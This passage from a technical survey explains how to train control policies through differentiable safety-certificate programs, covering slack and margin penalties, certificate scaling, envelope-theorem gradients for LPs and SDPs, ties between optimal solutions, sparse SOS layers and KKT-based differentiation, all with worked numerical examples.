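The printed update for step 2 adds to α a multiple of the state's change over one time step, so it would keep changing α even after α reached the correct value. A workable rule compares the model's predicted change in state with the change measured by the sensors. The implementation presumably does something similar, since Wang and colleagues report that α always converged in their experiments.

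Step 3 uses a discretised model, x′ = f(x, u), that gives the next state x′. Write G for the return from the current state onwards, G′ for the return from the next state, r for the reward and γ for the discount factor, and let subscripts denote derivatives. The chain rule gives

G_x = r_x + r_u π_x + γ G′_x (f_x + f_u π_x),
G_θ = r_u π_θ + γ G′_x f_u π_θ + γ G′_θ.

The algorithm sets both derivatives to zero after the last time step, then applies these formulas backward in time to the initial state. In a scalar example with time steps of 0.1, the dynamics are x′ = x + 0.1(x + u), with u = −θx, reward −x² and γ = 0.9. If θ = 0.5 and the trajectory starts at x = 1, the next state is 1.05. If the trajectory ends there, G_x at that state is −2 × 1.05 = −2.1. At the initial state, G_θ = 0.9 × (−2.1) × 0.1 × (−1) = 0.189. The return rises with θ because stronger feedback keeps the state closer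 to zero.

The two levels use different versions of the model. The return comes from a simulation that holds the input constant during each time step, whereas the certificate conditions use the original differential equation and an input that changes continuously.

In step 4, Wang and colleagues obtain c*_θ by differentiating the solution of the LP or SDP. *dOPT* (Yang, Magoon and colleagues, 2026) reduces this differentiation to a single symmetric linear system once a solver has found the optimum.

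Solving the certificate program during training has no effect on the policy unless its derivative reaches the update. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* tests this directly with a neural network that had to propose designs whose certified lower bound beat a reference value by 0.005. When training used the derivative of the bound, every evaluated design met the requirement. Every design failed when training solved just as many certificate programs but discarded the derivative, and also when it solved none.

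### Hard constraints, slack penalties and margin rewards

A hard constraint is the most direct way to require a certificate. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies one to systems with random disturbances. Its certificate is a neural network whose earlier layers are fixed, and an optimisation program solves for the weights of the last layer. The program is convex because the certificate and its expected rate of change are linear in those weights. Any feasible solution is a valid certificate, which guarantees that the system reaches its target and avoids the unsafe states with probability at least 1 − 1/b. The program maximises b. If a policy has no feasible certificate, the program has no optimal value to differentiate.

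The slack penalty does provide a derivative for infeasible policies, but its influence fades as the policy approaches safety. The push on θ is 2ρc*c*_θ, which is proportional to c* and so goes to zero with it. Suppose that, in the scalar example, each unit of θ costs one unit of return because strong feedback uses energy, so J = −θ. With c* = 2(1 − θ), the learner maximises

−θ − 4ρ(1 − θ)² for θ < 1,

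and the best choice is θ = 1 − 1/(8ρ). With ρ = 10, this is 0.9875. The state then grows so slowly that a trajectory from x = 1 takes about 55 time units to reach the unsafe set, but it does reach it. A larger ρ brings the optimum closer to 1, and no finite ρ brings it all the way.

A single update can still jump over the boundary. From θ = 0.5 with ρ = 10 and l = 0.1, the next value is 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1 + 40) = 4.4. The check passes at the next solve, and the stopping rule ends training with a return of about −4.4, although θ = 1 is also safe and would return −1. To get a better return, an engineer can continue training after the first success and keep the passing policy with the highest return.

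An unsquared penalty, ρc*, keeps the same slope in c* as c* approaches zero. In the example, any ρ above 0.5 pushes θ up to exactly 1. The objective has a corner at that boundary, where a gradient method with a fixed step tends to jump back and forth, and nothing in the objective pushes θ past 1. A policy that only just passes leaves no allowance for rounding errors in the solver or errors in α.

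A margin reward continues to train the policy after it has passed the check. The verifier maximises the margin t by which the conditions hold, so the optimum t* is positive for a policy that passes with room to spare and should be negative for one that fails. In its pendulum experiments, *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* requires −dV/dt ≥ γ throughout a region and passes the gradient of the margin γ to the controller. A constant margin can be positive only if the region excludes the target, because the system is at rest there and dV/dt is zero. Requiring −dV/dt ≥ t‖x‖² avoids this problem because both sides are zero at the target.

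For the scalar example with B = x² − 2, the corresponding condition is −dB/dt ≥ tx², which gives t* = 2(θ − 1). The slope of t* in θ is 2 for both safe and unsafe policies. Adding a multiple μt* to the return is still a poor design, because the total slope is then −1 + 2μ for every θ. The learner therefore lowers θ without limit when μ is 0.4, which makes the policy unsafe, and raises θ without limit when μ is 0.6, which wastes energy.

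A target margin τ gives a better balance. The learner's objective includes a penalty ρ(τ − t*)² while t* is below τ, and no penalty once t* reaches τ. In the example, the optimum is t* = τ − 1/(4ρ), so any τ above 1/(4ρ) gives a safe policy. With ρ = 10 and τ = 0.1, training settles at t* = 0.075 and θ = 1.0375. The same penalty weight left the slack version just short of safety. It is sufficient here because the target lies slightly beyond the safety boundary. In a real problem, nobody knows the threshold for τ in advance, but an engineer can start with a small τ and raise it if training settles on policies that fail.

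For inequality conditions, a single number c can measure both slack and margin. If c is allowed to be negative, a negative c means a margin of −c. This does not work for the equations in Wang and colleagues' formulation, because −c ≤ Eⱼ ≤ c has no solution when c is negative. An engineer can obtain a margin there by keeping the coefficient equations exact and requiring every eigenvalue of the Gram matrix Q to be at least t. A sufficiently negative t then admits any policy.

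Other methods connect a verifier to training without a slack or a margin. Some add violating states to the training data, but Chaudhury and colleagues point out that it is not obvious which states to add, or how many, in each round. They also describe methods that bound the set of states the system can reach and add a loss term based on that set. An early version estimated the gradient of this term numerically, and later ones made the reachable-set estimate differentiable.

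### Fixing the certificate's scale

If B is a barrier function, so is any positive multiple of B. This doesn't affect whether a certificate exists, but in a bilevel problem it can destroy the learning signal, because the solver can shrink every violation by scaling B down.

In the extreme case, the certificate is the zero function, which meets the non-strict barrier and Lyapunov conditions under any policy. Then c* and its derivative are zero for every θ, and the training loop stops after its first pass with an untrained policy. The SDP and LP that Wang and colleagues print do not exclude the zero function. Their LP conditions first appear with strict inequalities, which the zero function fails, but the version with slack uses non-strict ones. The certificates plotted in the paper are not zero, so the implementation may include a scale condition that the paper omits.

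Requiring B ≥ ε on the unsafe states, for some ε > 0, rules out the zero function as an exact solution. It does not give a good signal if the slack can relax this requirement as well, because B = 0 then violates the conditions by only ε. The slack can therefore never exceed ε, however dangerous the policy. For the scalar example with λ = 0, a quadratic B, constant multipliers and no restriction on x in the rate-of-change condition, the optimum can be worked out by hand. With d = 1 − θ, the slack is

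- c* = εd/(7d + 1.5) for d between 0 and 0.5;
- c* = εd/(6d + 2) for larger d.

With ε = 1, the policy θ = 0.5 has a slack of 0.1. The policy θ = −9, which drives the state away from zero twenty times as fast, has a slack of only 0.16, and no policy has a slack above 1/6. The derivative of the slack at θ = −9 is about −0.0005, so the learner gets almost no gradient from this much worse policy. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the slack of every policy is below 2 × 10⁻⁷, which a solver could easily report as zero.

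The remedy is to relax only the condition that depends on the policy. The solver must meet B ≤ 0 on the initial states and B ≥ 1 on the unsafe states exactly, and the slack applies only to the rate of change. The best quadratic in the example is then B = (x² − 1)/3, and

c* = (2/3)(1 − θ) for θ < 1.

The slack is now 0.33 at θ = 0.5 and 6.7 at θ = −9, and its slope is the same at both. This version can be infeasible, but only if no polynomial of the chosen degree separates the initial states from the unsafe ones. That condition does not depend on the policy, so the engineer can check this before training starts.

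For Lyapunov functions, the analogous condition is V(x) ≥ ‖x‖², again without slack. It excludes any function that is zero at a state other than the target, including the zero function.

Maximising a margin also requires an upper bound on V, because multiplying V by 10 multiplies the margin by 10. Without that bound, the best margin is infinite for every policy that can achieve a positive margin. If the program also allows V = 0, the best margin for a failing policy is zero, so the verifier's output again shows only whether a policy passes or fails.

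### A margin that stays flat

Holding a certificate's overall size constant does not always restore the signal. The following example is a derivation, not a failure reported in a published experiment.

A simple example is a discrete-time system in which each step takes x₁ to 2x₁ + u and x₂ to 0.5x₂. The policy u = −θx₁ multiplies x₁ by a = 2 − θ at each step, so the closed loop is x ← Ax with A = diag(a, 0.5). The state converges to zero when |a| < 1. At θ = 0.8, a is 1.2, so x₁ grows by 20 per cent per step.

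Take a quadratic energy V(x) = xᵀPx with a symmetric matrix P. Over one step, V falls by xᵀ(P − AᵀPA)x. A natural margin program is

maximise t over P and t, subject to P ⪰ 0, tr P = 1 and P − AᵀPA ⪰ tI,

where P ⪰ 0 means that P has no negative eigenvalues, tr P is the sum of its diagonal entries, and I is the identity matrix. The condition tr P = 1 prevents the solver from choosing P = 0 or making P arbitrarily large.

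Let p be the top-left entry of P, which cannot be negative. The top-left entry of P − AᵀPA is p(1 − a²), or −0.44p at a = 1.2. A symmetric matrix's smallest eigenvalue is never larger than any of its diagonal entries, so t ≤ −0.44p ≤ 0. The solver can reach zero with P = diag(0, 1), which makes P − AᵀPA equal to diag(0, 0.75), so t* = 0.

The same P gives t* = 0 at a = 2 or a = 100. The corresponding energy, V = x₂², ignores the unstable coordinate altogether. It never increases, and it isn't a Lyapunov function, because it is zero at every state with x₂ = 0. For any |a| > 1 the derivative of t* with respect to θ is zero, and the learner has no indication that it should raise θ. The margin becomes informative only after the policy is stable, when

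t* = 0.75(1 − a²)/(1.75 − a²) for 0.5 ≤ |a| < 1.

(The formula holds for smaller |a| too, but a learner that starts from an unstable policy never gets that far.)

The condition on the trace fixes the sum of the eigenvalues of P and lets one of them be zero. A lower bound on every eigenvalue closes this gap. The revised program is

minimise s over P and s, subject to I ⪯ P ⪯ MI and AᵀPA − P ⪯ sI,

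where M is a constant greater than 1 and the matrix inequalities confine the eigenvalues of P to the range from 1 to M. Now p is at least 1, so s ≥ p(a² − 1) ≥ 0.44 at a = 1.2. The choice P = I reaches this bound, because AᵀA − I = diag(0.44, −0.75). Hence s* = 0.44, and in general s* = a² − 1 for |a| > 1. The slope with respect to a is 2a = 2.4, so the slope with respect to θ is −2.4. Raising θ from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers s* from 0.44 to 0.21, and the learner can follow this direction until the policy is stable.

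The lower bound holds for any linear system of this kind. If A has an eigenvalue of size m > 1, applying the last condition to the corresponding eigenvector gives s* ≥ m² − 1. An unstable policy therefore has a positive slack, which grows at least as fast as the square of the policy's worst growth factor.

If s may be negative, the program also supplies a margin after the policy passes. For |a| just below 1, the solver makes P as large as its upper bound M permits, which gives s* = −M(1 − a²). The slope of s* is therefore close to 2 just above a = 1 and close to 2M just below it. With M = 100, the gradient becomes about a hundred times larger when the policy first passes, and a step length that suited the failing policies may be far too long. Restricting s to nonnegative values removes this increase, but also removes the margin.

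A small M keeps the jump small, but it can also make the check reject stable policies. For example, the matrix A with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, so every trajectory converges to zero. But a trajectory starting at (0, 1) first moves to (10, 0.5), whose squared length is 100.25. The energy there is at least 100.25 because P ⪰ I, and the starting energy is at most M because P ⪯ MI, so no allowed P makes the energy fall over that step unless M exceeds 100.25. If training stalls at a positive s*, the engineer can solve the program again with a larger M before concluding that the policy is the cause.

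## The gradient of the verifier's optimal value

The outer objective of Wang and colleagues contains the slack c* but not the corresponding certificate. A learner that trains on a margin likewise needs only the number t* from the verifier. This makes the derivative much simpler, because differentiating an optimal value does not require differentiating the solution that attains it.

The fertiliser example shows why. The farmer earns (4 − x)y − y²/2 from y units at a levy of x. If the levy rises from 2 to 2 + h, the farmer pays h more on each of the 2 units in use, which costs 2h. The farmer also cuts back by h units, but a small change in y hardly affects profit near the optimum, so this recovers only h²/2. The derivative of the best profit is therefore −2, which is minus the amount of fertiliser in use. Economists call this the envelope theorem. The government can't use it, because its objective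 x² + y² depends on the farmer's choice y and not on the farmer's profit.

### Deriving the rule

With constraints, the argument uses the Lagrangian. Let y contain everything the verifier solves for, including the certificate coefficients, the Gram matrices and the slack. The Lagrangian L(y, z; θ) is the objective plus the sum of each constraint's violation multiplied by its dual variable in z. In a convex problem whose dual has the same optimal value, an optimal pair (y*, z*) is a saddle point, meaning that y* minimises L when z = z*, z* maximises L when y = y*, and L at the pair equals the optimal value v(θ).

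Now change θ to θ′, with optimal pair (y′, z′). Since y′ minimises L(·, z′; θ′), putting y* in its place cannot lower L. Since z* maximises L(y*, ·; θ), putting z′ in its place cannot raise L. Subtracting the two gives

v(θ′) − v(θ) ≤ L(y*, z′; θ′) − L(y*, z′; θ),

and the same argument with the roles exchanged gives

v(θ′) − v(θ) ≥ L(y′, z*; θ′) − L(y′, z*; θ).

On each right-hand side, the two terms differ only in the problem data. Suppose that the optimal pair at θ is unique and that the pairs for nearby parameters stay bounded. Then (y′, z′) approaches (y*, z*) as θ′ approaches θ, and dividing by θ′ − θ squeezes the derivative to

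dv/dθ = ∂L/∂θ, evaluated at (y*, z*).

To apply the envelope rule, the engineer solves the program once, holds the optimal primal and dual variables fixed, and differentiates the program's data with respect to θ. The certificate usually changes with θ, but the derivation does not require its derivative.

### Linear programs: objective, right-hand side and matrix

For the linear program that minimises cᵀy subject to Ay = b and y ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is cᵀy + zᵀ(b − Ay), with y still restricted to nonnegative values. If θ can affect all the data, the rule becomes

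dv/dθ = (dc/dθ)ᵀy* + (db/dθ)ᵀz* − z*ᵀ(dA/dθ)y*.

Men, Freund and colleagues (2013), in *Fabrication-Adaptive Optimization, with an Application to Photonic Crystal Design*, state this formula for data that depend linearly on the parameters, building on a 1985 result of Freund's. They needed the third term because their design variables appeared in the constraint matrix, and they saw no simple change of variables that would remove them from it.

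The first two terms are familiar. As *Linear programming sensitivity measured by the optimal value worst-case analysis* (2023) states, the primal solution gives the derivatives with respect to the objective coefficients, and the dual solution gives those with respect to the right-hand side. The derivative with respect to a matrix entry needs both solutions. In the factory example, each thousand cars takes 4 per cent of the stamping capacity. If that figure rises to 4.1, the present plan of about 20,400 cars needs 2.04 more percentage points of capacity. At a shadow price of $0.681 million per point, the predicted loss is $1.39 million. Solving the program again gives a loss of $1.33 million, and the prediction gets closer to the actual loss as the change gets smaller.

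The optimal value also has different shapes in the three cases, and the literature often treats them separately. *Parametric Conic Linear Programming* credits Gauvin with separate formulas, published in 2001, for changes in the right-hand side, the costs and the matrix. According to *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (2026), the value is continuous and piecewise linear in an objective or right-hand-side parameter, but in a matrix parameter it is piecewise a ratio of polynomials. *Generalized derivatives of the optimal value of a linear program* (De Wolf and Smeers, 2021) gives a two-variable example: minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to ax₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. The value is 1 for a < 1 and 1/a for a ≥ 1, so it is neither convex nor concave. At a = 2, x₁ and the dual variable are both 1/2, and the rule gives −1/4, which is the derivative of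 1/a.

Policy parameters usually enter the matrix, because they multiply the unknown coefficients of B in the rate-of-change condition. The scalar system dx/dt = (1 − θ)x, with λ = 0 and B = β₂x² + β₀, gives a program small enough to write out. With the slack on the rate of change only, the verifier minimises c subject to

- β₂ + β₀ ≤ 0 (initial states);
- 4β₂ + β₀ ≥ 1 (unsafe states);
- 2(θ − 1)β₂ + c ≥ 0 (rate of change);
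- c ≥ 0.

At θ = 0.5, the optimum has β₂ = 1/3, and the multiplier of the third constraint is 1. The matrix entry 2(θ − 1) has derivative 2 in θ, so dc*/dθ = −1 × 2 × 1/3 = −2/3. This agrees with the formula c* = (2/3)(1 − θ) found earlier. If the engineer had fixed B in advance, β₂ would be a known number, and θ would appear only on the right-hand side.

A feedback gain typically appears in many matrix entries. *Sensitivity analysis for linear changes of the constraint matrix* (2024) studies this situation in an electricity infrastructure model where one uncertain efficiency scales several coefficients by the same factor. Computing the optimal value over a whole range of such a parameter is hard, but its derivative at one point is just the sum of the affected entries' contributions.

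### Semidefinite programs

For an SDP, let the constraints be that a symmetric matrix G(y, θ) has no negative eigenvalues and that h(y, θ) = 0. Yang and colleagues write the Lagrangian as f − ⟨M, G⟩ − νᵀh, where f is the objective, M is a symmetric matrix of multipliers with no negative eigenvalues, ν is the vector of multipliers for the equations, and ⟨M, G⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The envelope rule then reads

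dv/dθ = ∂f/∂θ − ⟨M*, ∂G/∂θ⟩ − ν*ᵀ ∂h/∂θ.

Applied to the slack program of Wang and colleagues, this gives a short formula. Let hₐ(θ, β) be the coefficient of monomial a in a certificate expression, and let μₐ be the multiplier of the constraint that bounds hₐ from above minus that of the constraint that bounds it from below. Then

c*_θ = Σₐ μₐ ∂hₐ/∂θ,

with β held at its optimal value and the sum running over every monomial in every condition. Whenever c* is positive, the absolute values of the μₐ add up to one. The gradient of the slack is therefore a weighted average of the slopes of the worst-matched coefficients, some with their signs reversed. With B = x² − 2 and λ = 0, the worst-matched coefficient is 2(θ − 1), with μ = −1, and the formula gives −2, the slope of c* = 2(1 − θ). Replacing ∂θ by ∂α gives, from the same solve, the sensitivity of the slack to the estimated physical parameters.

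Wang and colleagues instead treat the verifier as a map from θ to the pair (c*, β*) and split it into three steps: converting the problem to a standard cone program, solving that program and converting the solution back. They then use the chain rule to combine the derivatives of these steps. For the solving step, they differentiate the whole solution, including the certificate, although their outer objective uses only c*. Where that derivative exists, they get the same c*_θ as the envelope rule gives. However, the derivative requires more regularity to exist than the envelope rule needs, and computing it takes an extra linear solve. Their training method would have worked equally well with the formula above.

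### A two-mode example

Consider a discrete-time system with two state variables, in which each step multiplies x₁ by a₁ and x₂ by a₂. Let a₁² = 0.5 and a₂² = 0.75, so that both variables shrink, and let A = diag(a₁, a₂). The margin program from the previous section maximises t over P and t, subject to

P ⪰ 0, tr P = 1 and P − AᵀPA ⪰ tI.

Call the multiplier matrix of the last constraint Y. In the Lagrangian, A appears only in the term −⟨Y, AᵀPA⟩. Changing A by a small matrix dA changes this term by −2⟨PAY, dA⟩, so the gradient of t* with respect to A is

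−2P*AY*.

To find P*, we try a diagonal matrix with entries p and 1 − p. The diagonal entries of P − AᵀPA are then 0.5p and 0.25(1 − p). The smaller of them is largest when the two are equal, at p = 1/3, so P* = diag(1/3, 2/3) and t* = 1/6. To find Y*, we require the Lagrangian to be stationary in t and P. Stationarity in t gives tr Y = 1. Since P* has only positive eigenvalues, stationarity in P makes Y − AYAᵀ a multiple of the identity, so 0.5Y₁₁ = 0.25Y₂₂. The solution is Y* = diag(1/3, 2/3), the same matrix as P*.

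The derivative with respect to a₁ is −2 × (1/3) × 0.707 × (1/3) = −0.157. For a₂, it is −2 × (2/3) × 0.866 × (2/3) = −0.770. The off-diagonal entries of the gradient are zero, so a weak coupling between the two variables would not change the margin to first order. Raising a₂ reduces the margin almost five times as much as raising a₁ does, because the second variable shrinks more slowly.

A closed form for this example confirms the result. With mᵢ = 1 − aᵢ², the optimal margin is t* = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂). Its derivative with respect to m₁ is m₂²/(m₁ + m₂)² = 1/9, and m₁ changes with a₁ at the rate −2a₁ = −1.414. The product is −0.157. A central difference, computed by solving the program at a₁ ± 0.01, also gives −0.157. This check is worth running on any implementation because solvers use different sign conventions for multipliers.

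Keeping P* fixed and measuring how its margin changes with A, without the dual variables, gives the wrong gradient. At P*, both diagonal entries of P − AᵀPA equal 1/6. If a₁ rises, the first entry falls at a rate of 0.471, and the margin of the fixed P* falls with it. If a₁ drops, the first entry rises but the second stays at 1/6, so the margin does not improve. The optimal margin has a slope of −0.157 in both directions, because the solver can shift weight between the two entries. The multiplier Y₁₁ = 1/3 accounts for this shift, since 0.471 × 1/3 = 0.157. The rule gives this slope without requiring the rate at which p changes, which is 0.63 per unit of a₁.

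For a policy with closed loop A = F + GK, where K is a matrix of feedback gains, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to K as −2GᵀP*AY*. The formula also explains why the margin was flat for the unstable system in the previous section. The solver returned P* = diag(0, 1) there, so the entry of P*AY* for the growing variable is zero, however fast that variable grows.

### Ties between optimal solutions

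The rule can give different numbers for different optimal pairs. De Wolf and Smeers illustrate this with a program that maximises x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 3, x₁ + ax₂ ≤ 2 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. At a = 1, every point on the segment from (1, 1) to (2, 0) is optimal, and the multiplier of the second constraint is 1. The rule therefore gives −x₂, which can be any number from −1 to 0. The optimal value has a kink at a = 1, with slope −1 on the left and 0 on the right. If a solver returns the midpoint, (1.5, 0.5), the rule gives −0.5, which matches neither slope.

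One-sided derivatives still exist under suitable conditions. For a minimisation problem whose optimal primal and dual solutions form bounded sets, the rate of change of v when θ moves in direction d is

v′(θ; d) = min over optimal y of max over optimal z of (∂L/∂θ) · d.

This is Gol'shtein's theorem, and for LPs and SDPs whose data enter as above, it follows from the two inequalities in the derivation. *Generalized derivatives of optimal-value functions with parameterized convex programs embedded* (Song and Barton, 2024) uses an equivalent formula due to Hogan. For each optimal solution, the formula takes the best first-order adjustment that keeps the constraints satisfied, then takes the best result over all optimal solutions. Bonnans and Shapiro analyse more general problems with parameters in both the objective and the constraints. According to De Wolf and Smeers, Bonnans and Shapiro obtain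 an upper bound on the directional derivative for these problems.

When θ affects only the objective of a minimisation problem, the formula reduces to a minimum over optimal y. Any optimal solution the solver returns then gives a usable subgradient, meaning a slope between the left and right slopes. This is not guaranteed when θ affects the constraint matrix. De Wolf and Smeers prove that the products −z*y*ᵀ and their averages make up Clarke's generalised gradient, which consists of the limits of nearby gradients and all averages of those limits. But their theorem concerns the derivative with respect to the whole matrix, whereas a policy parameter moves the matrix along a single line. The slopes along that line can occupy a much narrower range.

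The scalar slack program has this problem at the safety boundary, θ = 1. We add the constraint β₂ ≤ 10 to keep the certificates bounded. At θ = 1 the slack is zero, β₂ can take any value from 1/3 to 10, and the multiplier p of the rate-of-change constraint can take any value from 0 to 1. The rule gives −2pβ₂, which ranges from −20 to 0, but the true slope is −2/3 on the left and 0 on the right. The min-max formula gives both slopes correctly. For increasing θ, the maximum over p is 0 for every β₂. For decreasing θ, the maximum is 2β₂, whose minimum is 2/3, which corresponds to a slope of −2/3. In the training loop of Wang and colleagues, a wrong gradient here does no harm because the update multiplies it by c* = 0. An unsquared penalty lacks that factor and could take a step thirty times too long.

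A simple check for nondegeneracy excludes some ties in advance. An optimal solution of an LP is nondegenerate if no more constraints hold with equality there than are needed to determine it. *Learning Linear Programs from Optimal Decisions* (2020), which uses the same products of primal and dual variables, cites a result that an LP with such a solution has only one dual solution. The uniqueness of the primal solution needs a separate check, because unless all the multipliers are zero, the product is unique only if the primal solution is also unique.

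Song and Barton offer a more thorough remedy for LPs. Their algorithm returns a valid element of the generalised gradient, even at a kink, by solving a sequence of at most 2p − 1 additional LPs, where p is the number of parameters. It can stop after two if the multipliers are unique. When θ multiplies β, as it does in a certificate search, their theorem requires a unique optimal certificate but not unique multipliers. It also assumes differentiable constraint functions, so it does not directly cover the eigenvalue constraint of an SDP.

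### When the value is continuous

Without some regularity, the optimal value can jump as θ changes. Suppose the verifier for the scalar system has no slack and instead maximises the size of the certificate, β₂, subject to (θ − 1)β₂ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ β₂ ≤ 1. The optimal value is 0 for θ < 1, where only β₂ = 0 is feasible, and 1 for θ ≥ 1. It therefore indicates only whether verification passes or fails, and its slope is zero on both sides of the jump.

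Slater's condition fails here. It requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, but at θ = 1 no β₂ makes (θ − 1)β₂ positive. De Wolf and Smeers cite a proof that an LP's optimal value is finite and locally Lipschitz if Slater's condition holds and the equations are linearly independent. Locally Lipschitz means that, near the current matrix, the value changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the matrix. Song and Barton prove the corresponding result for convex programs, assuming that Slater's condition holds near the current parameters and that the optimal solution at those parameters is unique. For SDPs, Slater's condition also ensures that the problem and its dual have the same optimal value, an assumption used to derive the envelope rule.

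A slack makes Slater's condition easy to meet because, for any policy, a large enough c strictly satisfies every relaxed inequality. The engineer has to check only the conditions that the slack does not relax, and these do not depend on θ. In the margin program above, P = I/2 with a very negative t is strictly feasible for every A, and the trace condition keeps P bounded, so t* is continuous even where the system is unstable. A barrier program may also need an upper bound on the coefficients β, because otherwise every multiple of a passing certificate may be optimal.

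A locally Lipschitz function has a gradient at almost every point. Men and colleagues similarly state that their formula holds for every choice of parameters outside a set of measure zero. This offers limited reassurance, because training does not choose θ at random. An unsquared slack penalty drives the policy towards the kink at the boundary where the slack reaches zero.

### Sparse SOS Layers

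*Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard) implements the envelope rule for SOS programs. A neural network predicts the coefficients of a polynomial, an SDP computes a certified value such as a lower bound or a margin, and the layer backpropagates the derivative of that value to the network.

The layer exploits the fact that in many large problems each variable interacts with only a few others. One of their examples is a chain,

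p(ξ) = 1 + Σ(ξᵢ⁴ + aᵢξᵢ) + Σ bᵢ ξᵢξᵢ₊₁,

where the network predicts aᵢ and bᵢ. Only neighbours appear in a product, so the solver can work with one small matrix for each neighbouring pair. The rows and columns of such a block correspond to the six monomials of degree at most two in the pair's variables. For ten variables, this gives nine 6 × 6 blocks in place of a single 66 × 66 matrix.

Each entry of these blocks is a moment, a number that the solver assigns to a monomial as if it were the monomial's average over some probability distribution. Neighbouring blocks share a variable, and equations require the moments of its powers to be the same in both blocks. The program minimises the sum of p's coefficients, each multiplied by the moment of its monomial, subject to these equations and to every block having no negative eigenvalues.

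The layer then works in three stages:

1. At setup, the engineer fixes the monomials, the blocks and the equations. The layer stores this template, together with a list of the solver entries that each predicted coefficient multiplies.
2. On a forward pass, the layer writes the new coefficients into those entries, solves the SDP, returns the optimal value and keeps the optimal moments.
3. On a backward pass, it reads the moment for each coefficient from the same list and multiplies it by the incoming gradient.

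The derivative of the value with respect to b₁ is therefore the moment of ξ₁ξ₂, which the solver has already computed. In a three-variable instance, Gursoy and Mansard report a moment of −0.15875, which finite differences match to five decimal places. The moment of ξ₂ is −0.40588, and its square equals the moment of ξ₂², 0.16474. An average of squares equals the square of the average only if ξ₂ does not vary, so the solver has located the minimum of p, near ξ₁ = 0.391 and ξ₂ = −0.406. A small increase in b₁ changes p at that point by ξ₁ξ₂ times the increase, so the derivative is the value of ξ₁ξ₂ there.

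The paper presents the envelope rule as an established result and claims nothing new about sensitivity. It adds a way to preserve sparsity through the backward pass, so that the layer never assembles a large matrix or differentiates the solution. The formal statement assumes that the primal and dual optimal values are equal, that the optimal solutions stay within a common bounded set, and that the feasible set does not depend on the learned parameters.

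The last assumption means that the layer can handle learned coefficients only in the objective. In the Gram-matrix form of an SOS program, the coefficients of p are on the right-hand side of the matching equations. Gursoy and Mansard therefore use the dual. For the problem of finding the largest γ such that p − γ is a sum of squares, the dual is the moment program, which has the coefficients of p in its objective. The moments are the multipliers of the matching equations, so the layer returns the same derivative as the right-hand-side term of the envelope rule.

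This is enough for a policy when the engineer has fixed the Lyapunov function V in advance, because the coefficients of −dV/dt are then known functions of θ. If the solver also searches for V, the policy parameters multiply the unknown coefficients β. The parameters therefore appear in the constraint matrix, and taking the dual only transposes that matrix. The published interface does not support this case, and learned operators are among its stated exclusions. The envelope rule still applies, but its third term needs both the primal and dual solutions, which standard interior-point solvers return.

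Even an accurate gradient is only the gradient of the relaxation. Gursoy and Mansard use "exact" in this sense, to mean the derivative of the program that the solver solves, up to its tolerance. In the scalar system, the check with B = x² − 2 and λ = −1 on the whole line rejects the safe policy θ = 1.2 with a slack of 0.6. The derivative of that slack with respect to θ is exactly −2, so reducing the slack moves the policy towards θ = 1.5, which is no safer.

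## The gradient of the certificate itself

The value gradient is enough when the training loss depends on the verifier only through its optimal value. Some losses also depend on the certificate. For example, an engineer may reuse the barrier function at run time, in a filter that overrides the policy's input whenever it would break the rate-of-change condition. For the scalar system dx/dt = x + u with B = x² − b and λ = −1, the filter allows only inputs with 2x(x + u) ≤ b − x². At x = 1, a barrier with b = 1.8 allows u up to −0.6, and one with b = 3.8 allows u up to 0.4. The filtered policy's energy use therefore depends on b, and training θ to reduce it requires the derivative of b with respect to θ.

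The loss can also depend on the size or shape of the certified region. If only the size matters, the engineer can often make it the verifier's objective, and the value gradient is again enough. The learner needs the solution gradient when its loss and the verifier's objective measure different things, as in the fertiliser example.

### Differentiating the optimality conditions

At the farmer's best choice, the derivative of profit is zero, so 4 − x − y = 0. This equation must still hold after a small change in the levy x, so differentiating it with respect to x gives dy/dx = −1. The gradient of the government's loss, x² + y², is then 2x + 2y · dy/dx = 2x − 2y, which is zero at the best levy found earlier, x = 2.

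Constraints add multipliers to the equations. Suppose a ration limits the farmer to y ≤ 3, and let z be its multiplier. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for an optimum are

y − (4 − x) + z = 0 and z(y − 3) = 0, with y ≤ 3 and z ≥ 0.

Differentiating the two equations gives

dy + dz = −dx and z dy + (y − 3) dz = 0.

At a levy of 2, the farmer buys 2 units and z = 0. The second equation gives dz = 0, so dy = −dx as before. At a levy of 0.5, the ration binds, with y = 3 and z = 0.5, and the second equation gives dy = 0. At a levy of exactly 1, y = 3 and z = 0, so the second equation becomes 0 = 0 and the system no longer determines dy. The farmer's response has a kink there, with slope 0 below a levy of 1 and −1 above it.

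Amos and Kolter applied this method to quadratic programs inside neural networks in *OptNet* (2017). A quadratic program minimises ½yᵀHy + qᵀy subject to Ey = e and Gy ≤ g. With multipliers ν for the equations and z for the inequalities, the differentiated KKT conditions are

- H dy + Gᵀ dz + Eᵀ dν = −(dH y + dq + dGᵀ z + dEᵀ ν);
- zᵢ(G dy)ᵢ + (Gy − g)ᵢ dzᵢ = −zᵢ(dG y − dg)ᵢ;
- E dy = −(dE y − de).

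The unknowns are dy, dz and dν, and the right-hand sides contain the changes in the data. Let K be the matrix that multiplies the unknowns. Let R be the matrix whose columns each hold the right-hand sides for one policy parameter, with the minus signs removed. If ℓ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to (y, z, ν), the gradient of the loss is −ℓ′ᵀK⁻¹R.

Computing K⁻¹R first would take one linear solve for each policy parameter and would produce the full Jacobian dy/dθ. The adjoint method solves Kᵀa = −ℓ′ once and then multiplies aᵀR, so a policy with ten thousand parameters needs a single solve. Katyal (2024), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures*, writes out the resulting formulas. For an entry Gᵢⱼ of the inequality matrix, where policy parameters usually appear in a certificate search, the gradient is

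zᵢ(aʸⱼ + aᶻᵢ yⱼ),

where aʸ and aᶻ are the parts of a that correspond to y and z. The factor zᵢ makes the gradient zero for any constraint with room to spare.

### Cone programs and CVXPYLayers

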